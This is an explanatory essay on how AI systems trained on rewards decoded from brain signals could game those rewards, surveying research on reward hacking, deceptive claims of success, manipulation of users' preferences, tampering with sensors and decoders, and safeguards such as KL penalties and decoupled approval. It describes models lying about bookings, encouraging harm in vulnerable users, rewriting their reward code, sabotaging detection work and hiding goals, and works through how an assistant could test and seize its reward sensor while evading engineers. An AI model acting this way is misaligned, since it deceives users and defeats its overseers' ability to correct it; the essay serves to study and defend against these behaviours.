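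Researchers can use implanted electrodes to run the same kind of search on individual neurons. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes experiments in which macaques saw computer-generated images for a tenth of a second each. Each image's score was the firing rate of a neuron or a small group of neurons, and an optimiser used the scores to propose the next images. The generated images need not look like ordinary photographs. According to *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity*, one such generator can produce combinations of contours, spots, colours and textures that resemble no particular object.

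The search can also use a model in place of a live brain. Researchers train the model to predict how neurons respond to natural images, then use it to create images that should excite those neurons most. When the animal sees these images, its measured responses match the predictions, according to the review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience*. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* describes a dataset of recordings from three macaques that saw 640 images of objects along with synthetic patterns, some of which were designed to "stretch" the activity of particular recording sites in V4, a later visual area.

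All of this concerns vision, and visual neurons can respond strongly to things nobody likes. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* comes closer to emotion. It describes images optimised to increase the activity predicted by models of the human amygdala and its subregions, but these images may not have the same effect on a person's amygdala.

None of these experiments optimised pictures or text for activity in the ventral striatum or the vmPFC. That could be much harder than finding the best contrast for V1, because the response to a reward depends on what the person expects, what they are trying to do and how much of it they have already had. But the cues that draw rats towards uncertain food rewards show that wanting can also depend on how something is presented. A system could look for such cues that are less obvious than a flashing checkerboard.

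A button protects people better against this kind of gaming. A flicker can strongly activate someone's visual cortex while they look for a way to turn it off, but they are unlikely to press "like". Buttons protect people less well against stimuli that increase wanting, because people do click on things they feel drawn to. Access to brain data matters a great deal because the search requires information about how strongly each stimulus activated the brain. A model such as TRIBE v2 could supply estimates for an average person, but a live recording would let the system adapt to a particular person.

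### False beliefs

If the travel assistant says it has booked the flight when it has not, the woman's brain may respond much as it would to a real booking. She is relieved, her EEG contains no error response, and the decoder correctly detects none. All the equipment is working properly, but the computer stores a reward for a false claim before she finds out at the airport that she has no booking.

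*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this situation with feedback from simulated users instead of brain signals. The assistant tried to make a booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. A second language model played the user and tended to give poor feedback when the assistant mentioned the error. After a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had worked. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

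In another of their tests, the assistant acted as a therapist. Most simulated users gave good feedback for sensible advice, but some vulnerable users gave it when the assistant encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use. Each user's character description hinted at which kind they were. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. This strategy earns the most reward, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98 per cent. It is also hard to detect, since this assistant scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

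The users were simulated, so the experiment cannot show how often real people would reward such behaviour. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, did use real people. They trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Evaluators had 3 minutes to judge an answer and 10 minutes to judge a program. For questions where the model was wrong both before and after training, Wen and colleagues counted how often the evaluators accepted the wrong output:

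| Task and source of reward | Accepted before training | Accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models more convincing but barely more accurate. For the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because pilot evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, so laziness does not explain why they were convinced.

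The question-answering results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original code had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The language model could therefore seldom find the right answer, and the reward model, which did not see the story at all, could not have recognised it. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared.

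They reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the problems, but they did not retrain that model. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback. However, they object that Wen and colleagues' experiments show little about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

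The correction helps in judging neural feedback because it suggests when a model can get more reward by misleading people. The model learned to sound convincing when it could not do the task and its judge could not check the answer. When both had the full story, answering correctly brought more reward. A brain response recorded in the first few seconds after an answer often resembles the faulty set-up, since the person has not had time to check anything. The risk should be lower where people can see the result, as when a robot puts a can in plain view.

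Ratings given at the same moment have the same weakness, because they depend on the same false belief. The woman's EEG might have an advantage at first, by revealing a doubt she was too polite or too hurried to mention. But if her doubt lowers the reward, training on the EEG will favour versions of the false message that raise less doubt, making the lie more convincing.

Access to brain data could make this much easier. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can use only tricks that work on annotators in general. With information about a particular user, it can choose tricks that suit that person. The assistant in their experiment had only a few lines about each user's character, but a model that received the woman's brain responses as input could learn which subjects she knows well and which claims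 she accepts without questioning them.

### Lasting changes in the person

An AI system can also raise its reward by changing what the person wants. The person's approval is then real and may not depend on a false belief, but they might have objected to the change if asked beforehand.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe this mathematically. They write θ for everything about a person that affects how they judge an event, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. If the person judges each step as they are at that time, the total reward over H steps is

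U = R_θ₀(step 0) + R_θ₁(step 1) + … + R_θ₍H−1₎(step H − 1)

The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first he hates this and scores it −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he scores each further dose at +100. If doing nothing earns zero, the total from always showing him such material is

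−100 + 100(H − 1)

This comes to zero over two steps, 100 over three and 800 over ten. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though the original Bob would want it never to. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible states of mind and a one-way change between them. A system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it raises the long-run average reward.

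A live brain-based reward fits this formula closely because the headset records the person's current state, including any effects the system has already had on them. With predicted feedback, a reward model trained on Bob's early recordings keeps his original standards, so the system gains nothing directly by winning him over. But the model would also fail to reflect any good reasons he later has for changing his mind.

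Even a fixed standard can reward a change that the person comes to regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system rewarded for serving that ambition encourages him to write. Once he has become a poet he hates it, but the system keeps encouraging him because its reward is still based on his old preferences.

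Planning only one step ahead does not remove the problem either. Clickbait raises engagement at once, and a short-sighted system ignores the later loss of trust. Still, many slow changes in a person would raise the reward only over a long period. Training that scores one answer at a time gives a system little incentive to cause such changes, but training on months of conversation with the same user would give it more. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two steps, but they attribute this to unstable training.

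There is some evidence from *decoded neurofeedback* that a loop based on brain recordings can change what people like. In this technique, a decoder compares a person's fMRI activity with a target pattern, and the person receives a reward when the two are similar. *Generative AI-based closed-loop fMRI system* (Kasahara, Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which this changed people's preferences for faces without their intent or awareness. Other experiments reduced fear responses or altered how confident people felt. Researchers chose the targets and rewarded the participants, so these results do not show that an AI system would discover such changes by itself.

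Kasahara and colleagues propose an experiment that would come closer, though they report no results from it. A decoder would estimate how strongly a person was in some mental state, and an image generator would use the estimate to make pictures that strengthened that state. Meanwhile, the person would try to keep their brain activity away from it. An earlier study suggests that people can deliberately make their brain activity harder to decode. The experiment would test whether they can keep this up against a generator that adapts to them.

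A system might also benefit from a change that has nothing to do with preferences, because people get used to errors. ErrPs shrink when errors are common, so a machine that errs often could become harder to catch. In the example of actions A and B, suppose B's frequent errors wore down the viewer's response. B would earn more than A once the decoder's detection rate for B's errors fell below 40 per cent:

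0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.26

Nobody has shown that repeated errors lower detection that far. An experiment with a live viewer could find out.

Rewards based on behaviour are just as vulnerable to lasting changes in the person. Carroll and colleagues' main practical example is a recommender system trained on clicks. Similarly, a viewer who is tired of reporting mistakes may stop pressing the button. Brain data could still make influence easier by showing that it was starting to work. If Bob's brain began to respond more positively to conspiracy theories before he clicked on any, the system would get an early signal to continue.

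### Interference with the sensor, decoder or records

Finally, the system could change how the equipment measures or records the person's opinion, rather than the opinion itself. It could do some of this without access to the computer. Eye movements and frowns change the voltage on the scalp, so a message that makes the woman look to one side could alter the recording without changing what she thinks. If the decoder treats that voltage as a sign of satisfaction, the layout of the message affects the reward.

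Missing data can also let an AI raise its reward without doing what the person wants. Suppose engineers assign a reward of zero whenever the headset loses contact. A robot arm that has been receiving −0.3 per move then gets a higher reward when the person shifts in their chair and the electrodes slip. If one of the arm's movements tends to make the person shift, the arm can learn to repeat that movement without understanding what a headset is.

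The system can influence the decoder through recalibration. Engineers may update a decoder on recordings made while people use the AI system, and the system's behaviour affects those recordings. If the assistant hides its failed bookings while the recordings are being made, the woman will label those conversations as satisfactory, and the updated decoder will learn from her labels.

A system with permission to run programs on the same computer could also change the decoder's settings, replace a recording or edit the stored reward. The policies that controlled the robot arms could do none of this because they could only choose movements. An assistant that installs software and manages files for its user might be able to, though it would not necessarily do so.

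Stored button presses are as easy to overwrite as stored brain scores, but a button has fewer parts to interfere with. It has no electrodes that slip and no decoder to recalibrate. People can also usually remember whether they pressed a button, while few could tell whether a stored EEG recording was theirs. For overwriting stored data, permission to change the data matters more than permission to read it. But a system that had seen many real recordings could produce more convincing false ones, which would make the interference harder to discover.

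## Would an AI trained this way tamper with its reward?

A travel assistant that can edit its decoder's settings may have no reason to do so. Researchers have studied when an agent would have a reason, mostly with mathematical models of agents that always choose the action they expect to bring the most reward. They disagree about whether ordinary training produces such agents, but the models show what would follow if it did.

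### Agents that can alter their own inputs

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device called the *delusion box*. It sits between an agent and its surroundings and can change anything the agent observes, including its reward. The agent writes the program that the box runs. For the travel assistant, the box could be a few lines of code that receive the decoder's score and pass on a higher one.

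The agents in the paper are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and their rewards run from 0 to 1. Suppose an agent gives probability P to the existence of a delusion box. If the box exists and the agent leaves it alone, it expects an average reward of r̄. Programming the box to report full reward earns at least P. Leaving it alone earns at most

P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1

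This generously assumes that an honest agent gets full reward if there is no box. Even so, using the box is the better choice once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

When r̄ is 0.7, the threshold is 0.77. An agent that earns 0.95 honestly has to be about 95 per cent sure that the box exists for tampering to be worthwhile, and an agent that already earns full reward has nothing to gain from tampering.

Agents that don't seek reward can have the same problem. According to Ring and Orseau, an agent built to reach a goal will use the delusion box to fake evidence that it has reached the goal if faking it takes fewer steps than reaching it. An agent built to predict its observations will use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent built to learn as much as possible about its environment avoids constant use of the box, because it learns little from observations it has programmed itself. Hibbard's *Wireheading,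 the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* compares the box to the electrodes in Olds and Milner's rats.

The reward-seeking agent has to falsify only its reward, so it can still see the rest of the world accurately. This matters if someone else can change or delete its code. Ring and Orseau argue that, under simplified conditions, the agent then behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive, because the box guarantees full reward and only the loss of the agent's code can end that. A travel assistant in this position would keep booking flights only if doing so kept its engineers from repairing the decoder. However, no real system can compute what AIXI computes, and Ring and Orseau support most of their results with arguments rather than rigorous proofs.

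### The path from action to reward

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways an agent could gain by tampering with its reward process. *Reward function tampering* changes the program that turns information about the world into a reward, or the feedback that trains this program. Editing the decoder's settings would be an example. *Input tampering* changes the information the program receives, as would happen if the AI made the headset's electrodes slip.

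Their main example is a simple grid game in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The designers want the agent to deliver diamonds and not rocks, so the correct settings are +1 for θ_diamond and −1 for θ_rock. But the agent can switch either setting by walking onto a particular square. Suppose there is one diamond and two rocks. With the correct settings, the agent earns at most 1, by delivering only the diamond. If it switches θ_rock to +1, it can deliver everything and earn 3.

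In another version, the agent cannot change the settings but can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. The reward depends on how many diamonds appear in the goal area, so the agent earns the most by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal.

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with diagrams in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first can affect the second. However capable an agent is, it can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. Such a chain does not prove that the agent has the incentive, because an arrow in it might stand for an effect that is very weak or that only lowers the reward.

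Everitt and colleagues don't discuss brain recordings, but their rule is easy to apply to them. The designers intend the chain set out earlier, from the assistant's action through the woman's brain to the stored reward. Engineers can lock the decoder's settings, which removes the arrow from the assistant to the settings. They cannot remove the arrow from the assistant to her brain, because then she would not be reacting to the assistant's work. The assistant would use the same chain to inform her or to manipulate her, so the rule cannot distinguish the two. A rating button has the same problem, since she has to see the result before rating it.

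Applied to the experiments described earlier and to two possible future systems, the rule gives these answers:

| Set-up | Can the agent affect the person's brain? | Can it affect the recording? | Can it affect the decoder or stored score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm, replayed EEG | No | No | No |
| Simulated arm, recorded fNIRS | No | No | No |
| Simulated car, predicted brain response | No | No recording during training | No |
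| Real arm, live viewer, fixed decoder | Yes | Yes, for instance by making the viewer shift | No |
| Assistant with computer access, live user, recalibrated decoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in every column rules out tampering but not other kinds of reward hacking. The simulated car could still learn to seek roads where its network wrongly predicts a calm driver.

Everitt and colleagues add that an agent loses information it needs when it corrupts its own observations. A self-driving car that covers its camera to fool its reward function can no longer see the road. If the reward function has a separate source of information, the agent can tamper with that source and lose nothing it needs, so the incentive is stronger. Most designs for neural feedback have such a separate source, because they send the EEG only to the decoder. Letting the assistant use the EEG as well would give it a reason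 to keep the recording accurate, but would also give it information about the woman's reactions that makes it easier to manipulate her.

### Does the reward mean satisfaction or a number?

The agents in these models already know how their reward works, but an agent in the real world would have to learn it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that having to learn this can lead an agent to tamper with its reward. When people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

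In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the idea with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and a computer passes it to the agent as reward. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Under the *distal* hypothesis, its reward is the number on the box, while under the *proximal* hypothesis, its reward is the number the camera sees. Both fit its past rewards because the camera has always read the box correctly. Holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera would show that the proximal hypothesis is correct.

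A brain-based reward involves more causal steps, so there are more hypotheses about what it depends on. The assistant's reward could depend on whether the woman has a ticket, whether she believes she has one, what her brain is doing, or what the headset's software reports. In normal use, these nearly always agree.

The argument needs six assumptions:

1. An advanced agent will form hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
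2. It will plan rationally under uncertainty and recognise when information is worth acquiring.
3. It will not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis.
4. It will be able to test the hypotheses cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules something out, an agent with a wide enough choice of actions can probably do it.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

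Cohen thinks the third assumption fails for an agent that only plays chess, because "I get reward for winning at chess" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess games and records the results. The agent would also struggle to test the more complicated hypothesis just by moving chess pieces. But an assistant that works with computers already has to model them in detail, so a hypothesis about its own reward software adds little complexity.

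Designers could try to rule out the proximal hypothesis by marking some rewards as false. For example, they might hold paper in front of the camera and press a button that means "ignore this one". Cohen replies that the new evidence fits a slightly revised hypothesis just as well, namely that reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. He leaves open whether enough such exceptions could make the proximal hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider. With a headset, the revised hypothesis would be that reward is whatever the software reports after its quality checks.

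The first four assumptions are enough to conclude that the agent would test the hypotheses and then favour the sensor. Cohen and colleagues go much further, arguing that an agent trying to keep its sensor at the maximum for as long as possible would gain from removing even tiny risks to the sensor, including the people who might switch it off. In an article for The Decoder, they wrote that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. That conclusion depends on the last two assumptions, which concern how much power an agent can gain over everyone else, so someone could reject both and still expect a capable assistant to interfere with a headset.

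### A worked example

Suppose the assistant gives 10 per cent credence to the hypothesis that its reward is whatever the sensor reports, and 90 per cent to the hypothesis that its reward depends on whether the woman gets what she wants. Honest work earns an average of 0.7 per task under either hypothesis. Seizing the sensor earns 1 if the sensor hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false. The expected reward from seizing it is therefore equal to the assistant's credence in the sensor hypothesis:

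| Credence in the sensor hypothesis | Honest work | Seizing the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 0.70 | 0.95 |

At 10 per cent, the assistant works honestly. Now suppose it can run a cheap test. It makes the software report a high score for a moment while the woman reads a dull email, and checks whether its own reward rises. If the sensor hypothesis is true, a rise has a probability of 85.5 per cent. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 per cent, because the woman might happen to enjoy the email. After seeing a rise, the assistant's credence is

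(0.10 × 0.855) / (0.10 × 0.855 + 0.90 × 0.005) = 0.95

Seizing the sensor is now the better choice, at 0.95 against 0.7.

The assistant also has to decide whether the test is worth running. Before the test, it gives a rise in reward a probability of 9 per cent, which is the denominator of the formula. A rise would let it earn 0.25 more on each later task, so the expected gain from the test is 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.0225 per remaining task. If running the test means giving up the full reward for one task, the expected gain is larger than the loss when at least 32 tasks remain. An assistant that plans only a few tasks ahead would skip the test and carry on honestly.

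In ordinary training, the sensor hypothesis is true. The learning algorithm uses the stored number regardless of what the woman feels, so a careful test would tend to confirm the hypothesis. The assistant in this example starts to tamper because it understands its situation better than before, and more intelligence would not correct this behavior.

The risk of being caught lowers the expected reward from tampering. If the engineers would notice with probability q and cut the reward to zero, seizing the sensor has an expected reward of 0.95 × (1 − q). Honest work has a higher expected reward when q is above about 26 per cent. An assistant that can hide its interference is less likely to be caught, so it has more reason to tamper.

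### Does training produce agents that seek reward?

In the worked example, the assistant compares two actions by the reward it expects from each. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that training usually produces systems that decide this way. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever the system was doing when the reward arrived, and that this doesn't necessarily make the system care about reward.

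Some common training methods, called policy gradients, make this easy to see. In simplified form, they change the policy's parameters θ after each action by

Δθ = η × R × ∇ log π_θ(a|s)

Here a is the action the system took in situation s, R is the reward that followed, η sets the size of the change, and the last term is the direction that makes the same action more likely next time. The reward only scales the change. The policy does not need to represent reward at all. Actions the system never tries are never reinforced.

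Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations the robot used to recognise the trash and move its arm. Later, the robot may learn that the button exists and what it does. But training has never reinforced decisions aimed at getting the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would try to press it.

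One objection is that training selects for systems that earn a lot of reward. Turner answers that evolution selected for spreading genes, yet people don't make that their main goal. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward. If the robot gets reward only when the trash is in the bin, a robot that cares about getting trash into the bin will do as well as one that cares about the button. A capable robot that cares about trash could also foresee that pressing its own button would change what it cares about, and so have a reason not to press it.

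Mathematical guarantees that reinforcement learning finds the best policy assume that the agent tries everything often enough, which real systems do not do. If a robot arm had a one-in-a-million chance per attempt of hitting on a way to tamper, it would have only about a 10 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100,000 attempts. If it did tamper, though, the high reward would make it more likely to do so again. Turner advises keeping the button out of an AI's reach until it can understand what pressing it would do.

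He thinks some people do care about reward for its own sake, and expects that capable AI systems may too, as a weaker, secondary motive. In 2023 he added a note to the essay limiting its claims to policy gradient methods that do not use a model of the world.

In a reply to the essay, Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, argued that once a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they will lead to reward tends to get more reward than trying to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. He thought a system would learn to pursue the task instead only if reward and task matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. In another reply, Lukas Finnveden made a similar point about small mismatches, arguing that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the person will rate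 most highly.

This is a serious problem for neural feedback, where mismatches are common. If the decoder regularly misses one type of mistake, as it did with action C earlier, a system that attends to the decoder will get more reward than one that attends only to the task, so training will tend to favor attending to the decoder.

Byrnes accepted part of the argument but would limit it to agents that plan with a model of the world, and would claim only that such an agent "won't necessarily" try to maximise reward. In early training, completing the task and getting reward usually go together, so the agent may come to want either or both, and Byrnes thinks it is hard to predict which. If it ends up wanting mainly to complete the task and understands its situation, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

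Limited exploration gives much less protection against tampering when an agent can plan. The robot arm has to tamper by chance before training can reinforce tampering, but an agent with a good model of the world can predict that changing a file would raise its score, even if it has never changed one. Whether it changes the file depends on how it ranks its plans. If it ranks them by predicted reward, the worked example applies.

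Cohen's first assumption also partly answers Turner. Cohen describes an agent that plays several unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out in the first few rounds of each game what earns reward, and then pursue it. A fixed habit such as picking up trash would not be enough. A general assistant faces a similar problem when it starts working for a new user whose tastes it does not know.

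Even an agent that is indifferent to reward might interfere with it. Turner quotes his colleague Quintin Pope, who thinks an AI would probably want to control the button to prevent changes to its values that it would not endorse. Suppose training has left the travel assistant with a strong tendency to find the cheapest flight. If the woman's EEG starts to penalise dawn departures, the assistant could preserve that tendency by disabling the headset. It would lose reward by doing so, which a theory of reward-seeking would not predict.

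### Robot arms and capable assistants

Today's brain-signal experiments fit Turner's description well. Their policies are small networks with no model of a headset or a computer, and in most cases the agent cannot affect the decoder or the recordings. If one of these agents found a strange way to earn reward, the most likely explanation would be a flaw in the reward formula or the decoder.

The argument about reward-seeking applies better to a capable assistant that gets live feedback. Such an assistant may plan many steps ahead and have access to the computer that stores its scores. It would probably also start from a language model that has read about headsets, decoders and reward hacking, so it would not have to discover the idea of tampering by accident. Turner acknowledges that using a pretrained language model changes the starting point for reinforcement learning, and that he had not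 yet tried to analyse how.

The assistant still might not tamper with its reward. It could have learned to be helpful, it might not know that its reward comes from a headset, or it might expect its engineers to notice. But the main protection in the robot experiments is that the agent cannot reach the equipment, and the assistant would not have that protection.

### Evidence from language models

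Researchers have tested some of this directly in language models. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. Early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the model access to a mock copy of the code that computed its reward. They had never trained it to change that code.

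The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, about 0.14 per cent. In seven of those cases, it also edited the tests that might have revealed the change. A comparison model that had not been trained on the series of tasks never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the model not to flatter users made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it. Because the rate was very low and the researchers had built the tasks to encourage gaming, the experiment showed only that milder forms of gaming can lead to tampering.

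*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment closer to ordinary practice. Researchers at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, in one version by adding documents about them to its training text. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training, chosen because a model could cheat on them. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. This falsifies the measurement itself, as a program that replaced the decoder's output would.

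The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. It also cooperated with fictional malicious users and sometimes reasoned about hiding its real goals. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations resembling that training, but some of the misbehaviour persisted on longer tasks with tools.

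These results support parts of both positions. Training produced a model that falsified its own test results, so Turner's argument offers little reassurance about capable systems that already know how to cheat. But the sabotage did not earn the model any reward, so a simple desire for reward does not explain it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated. The model was rewarded for much the same behaviour but learned something different from it, as one would expect from Turner's account.

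No published study appears to have tested whether an AI system would tamper with a reward decoded from brain activity. The experiments with language models used programs and test scores, so any evidence of interference was in a file. Some of their findings should carry over, since a stored brain score is also a file. Nobody knows whether a system that has learned to use words to get falsely high scores from a decoder would also alter the decoder if it could.

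A first test could use old EEG recordings. Researchers would give a language-model agent office tasks, compute its reward by running a decoder on the recordings, and keep the decoder's settings in a file the agent can edit. Other agents would receive the same scores from a simulated rating button whose settings file is equally exposed. At the rate of tampering Denison and colleagues found, each group would need about 7,300 trials to produce ten cases. The comparison would show whether agents treat a brain-based score differently from one that comes from a button. Testing whether agents would also learn to disturb the electrodes or change the person's reactions would require someone to wear the headset while the agent learns.

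## Which safeguards would work for brain-based rewards?

A system can raise a brain-based reward without doing its job. It can exploit errors the decoder misses, excite the brain, create false beliefs, change the person, or interfere with the equipment. Researchers designed most safeguards against reward hacking for rewards based on ratings, game scores and test results. Some apply to brain signals unchanged, but others require the person to make the kind of considered judgement that brain signals were supposed to replace.

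### Limits on optimisation

The simplest safeguard is to record people first, freeze the decoder, and train only on the stored data. The system then can't change anyone's tastes or disturb a headset during training. Most neural feedback experiments already work this way. However, the data go out of date and cover only the topics that were recorded, so a dataset about flights contains no reactions to hotels.

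Stored data can still include the results of earlier failures. If the woman in the Lisbon example believed a false report of a booking, her recording shows no error, and a model trained on it learns that such reports are good. Everitt and colleagues developed their theory of tampering for agents that learn while they act. They expect many of their results to apply to offline training in some form, but did not work out the details.

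The KL penalty, which penalises a model for departing from its earlier behaviour, limits all five routes to some extent. Suppose an answer that fools the decoder scores 1 point more than an honest one, and the original model gives it once in 1,000 times. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, training can multiply the odds of that answer by e², or about 7, so it appears in 0.7 per cent of cases. If β is 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the answer appears in 96 per cent of cases. A strong penalty therefore gives substantial protection, but it limits genuine improvements just as much.

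The penalty depends on how unusual an answer is, not on how harmful it is. A screen full of flashing colours is very rare in a chatbot's ordinary output, so it receives a large penalty. "I have booked your flight" is a common sentence, so it receives almost no penalty, even when it is false. This is equally true whether the reward comes from ratings or brain signals.

Engineers can also train several decoders and use the lowest score any of them gives. In the earlier example, action C earned more than the safer action A because the decoder caught only 20 per cent of C's errors. Now add two decoders that catch 80 per cent of all errors, including C's, and wrongly flag 20 per cent of correct actions. If the three decoders make their mistakes independently and one flag is enough to cost a point, the averages become:

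- A: −(0.10 × 0.992 + 0.90 × 0.488) = −0.54
- C: −(0.30 × 0.968 + 0.70 × 0.488) = −0.63

A now gets more reward than C, as it should, but almost half of all correct actions get flagged, which slows learning. Real decoders would also be less independent than these, because decoders trained on the same recordings are likely to have the same gaps. They would also all read the same person's brain. If the robot's elbow blocks that person's view of the glass it knocks over, there will be no error signal for any decoder to detect, so a second viewer standing elsewhere would help more than a second decoder.

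Another option is to collect the highest-scoring outputs, have people check them carefully, and retrain the decoder or reward model on the corrected labels. This targets the mistakes the system has learned to exploit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this "patching" and point out that it works only if somebody can detect the bad behaviour. They think patching and penalties like the KL term will be enough in the short term, but will stop working as AI systems learn strategies that people do not understand.

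With brain signals, patching can also repeat the original mistake. If a high-scoring output deceives people, new recordings of their reactions will show satisfaction, so the new labels have to come from people who know whether the ticket exists. Recording reactions to 500 outputs in each of ten rounds would take about 39 hours at the image experiment's pace of 28 seconds per trial.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

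An ordinary agent that plans to change its reward function scores the later steps of the plan with the changed version. Everitt and colleagues analyse an alternative in which the agent scores every future step with the function it has when it makes the plan. In symbols, an agent planning at time k replaces

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)  with  Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

where S_t is the state of the world at a later time t, and Θ stands for the settings of the reward function.

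In the grid game with one diamond and two rocks, switching the setting for rocks and delivering everything is worth 1 − 2 = −1 by the current settings, while delivering only the diamond is worth 1. Similarly, the travel assistant would gain nothing by planning to edit its decoder, because it would judge the plan with the unedited decoder.

One version of this agent takes into account that it will later follow whatever reward function is then in place, so it has a reason to protect its current one. In a version of the game where the settings initially reward rocks instead of diamonds, this agent avoids the user who would correct them and keeps collecting rocks. The other version plans as if its reward function would never change, so it has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects the settings, and the agent then collects diamonds. Engineers who expect to recalibrate a decoder would want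 the version that ignores future changes to its reward function.

The argument depends on the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This is reasonable when the reward function is a settings file, but a brain-based reward function includes a person, and changing her changes what she does. Suppose the assistant judges its plans by the woman's present wish to save for a flat. It would gain nothing by making her easier to please, but it could gain by making her lose interest in travel, because she would then save more.

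There is also a practical problem, because a decoder can score only existing recordings, and nobody can record the woman's present brain reacting to next year's events. The agent would need a model to predict her reactions, and that model would make errors.

Everitt and colleagues also consider using the reward function that people would have given an agent if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy. For brain signals, engineers could approximate this with recordings of people who had never used the system. The system could not shift a standard based on those recordings, but the standard would be other people's and would not account for any good reasons the woman had for changing her mind.

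Judging by current settings does not stop an agent from corrupting the information its reward function receives, for example by loosening the headset. One remedy is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world. An assistant that knew there was no ticket would then get a low reward whatever the woman thought. But engineers would need to read those beliefs reliably, and if they could, they would have little need for the EEG to check whether the booking had worked.

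### Decoupled approval

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, proposed that a person should judge a different action from the one the agent carries out. Each step of training works like this:

1. The agent draws an action from its policy and carries it out.
2. It independently draws another action from the same policy and asks the person about it.
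3. The person scores this proposed action, taking its long-term consequences into account.
4. Training makes the proposed action more or less likely according to the score, and does not reinforce the action the agent carried out.

Suppose there are two possible actions, and the agent chooses each half the time. People give honest work a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, but carrying out the tampering adds 5 to whatever score the computer records next. If the person judged the action the agent had just taken, tampering would earn 5 and honest work 1. With decoupled approval, the recorded scores are:

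| Action carried out | Score when the person judges honest work | Score when the person judges tampering |
|---|---|---|
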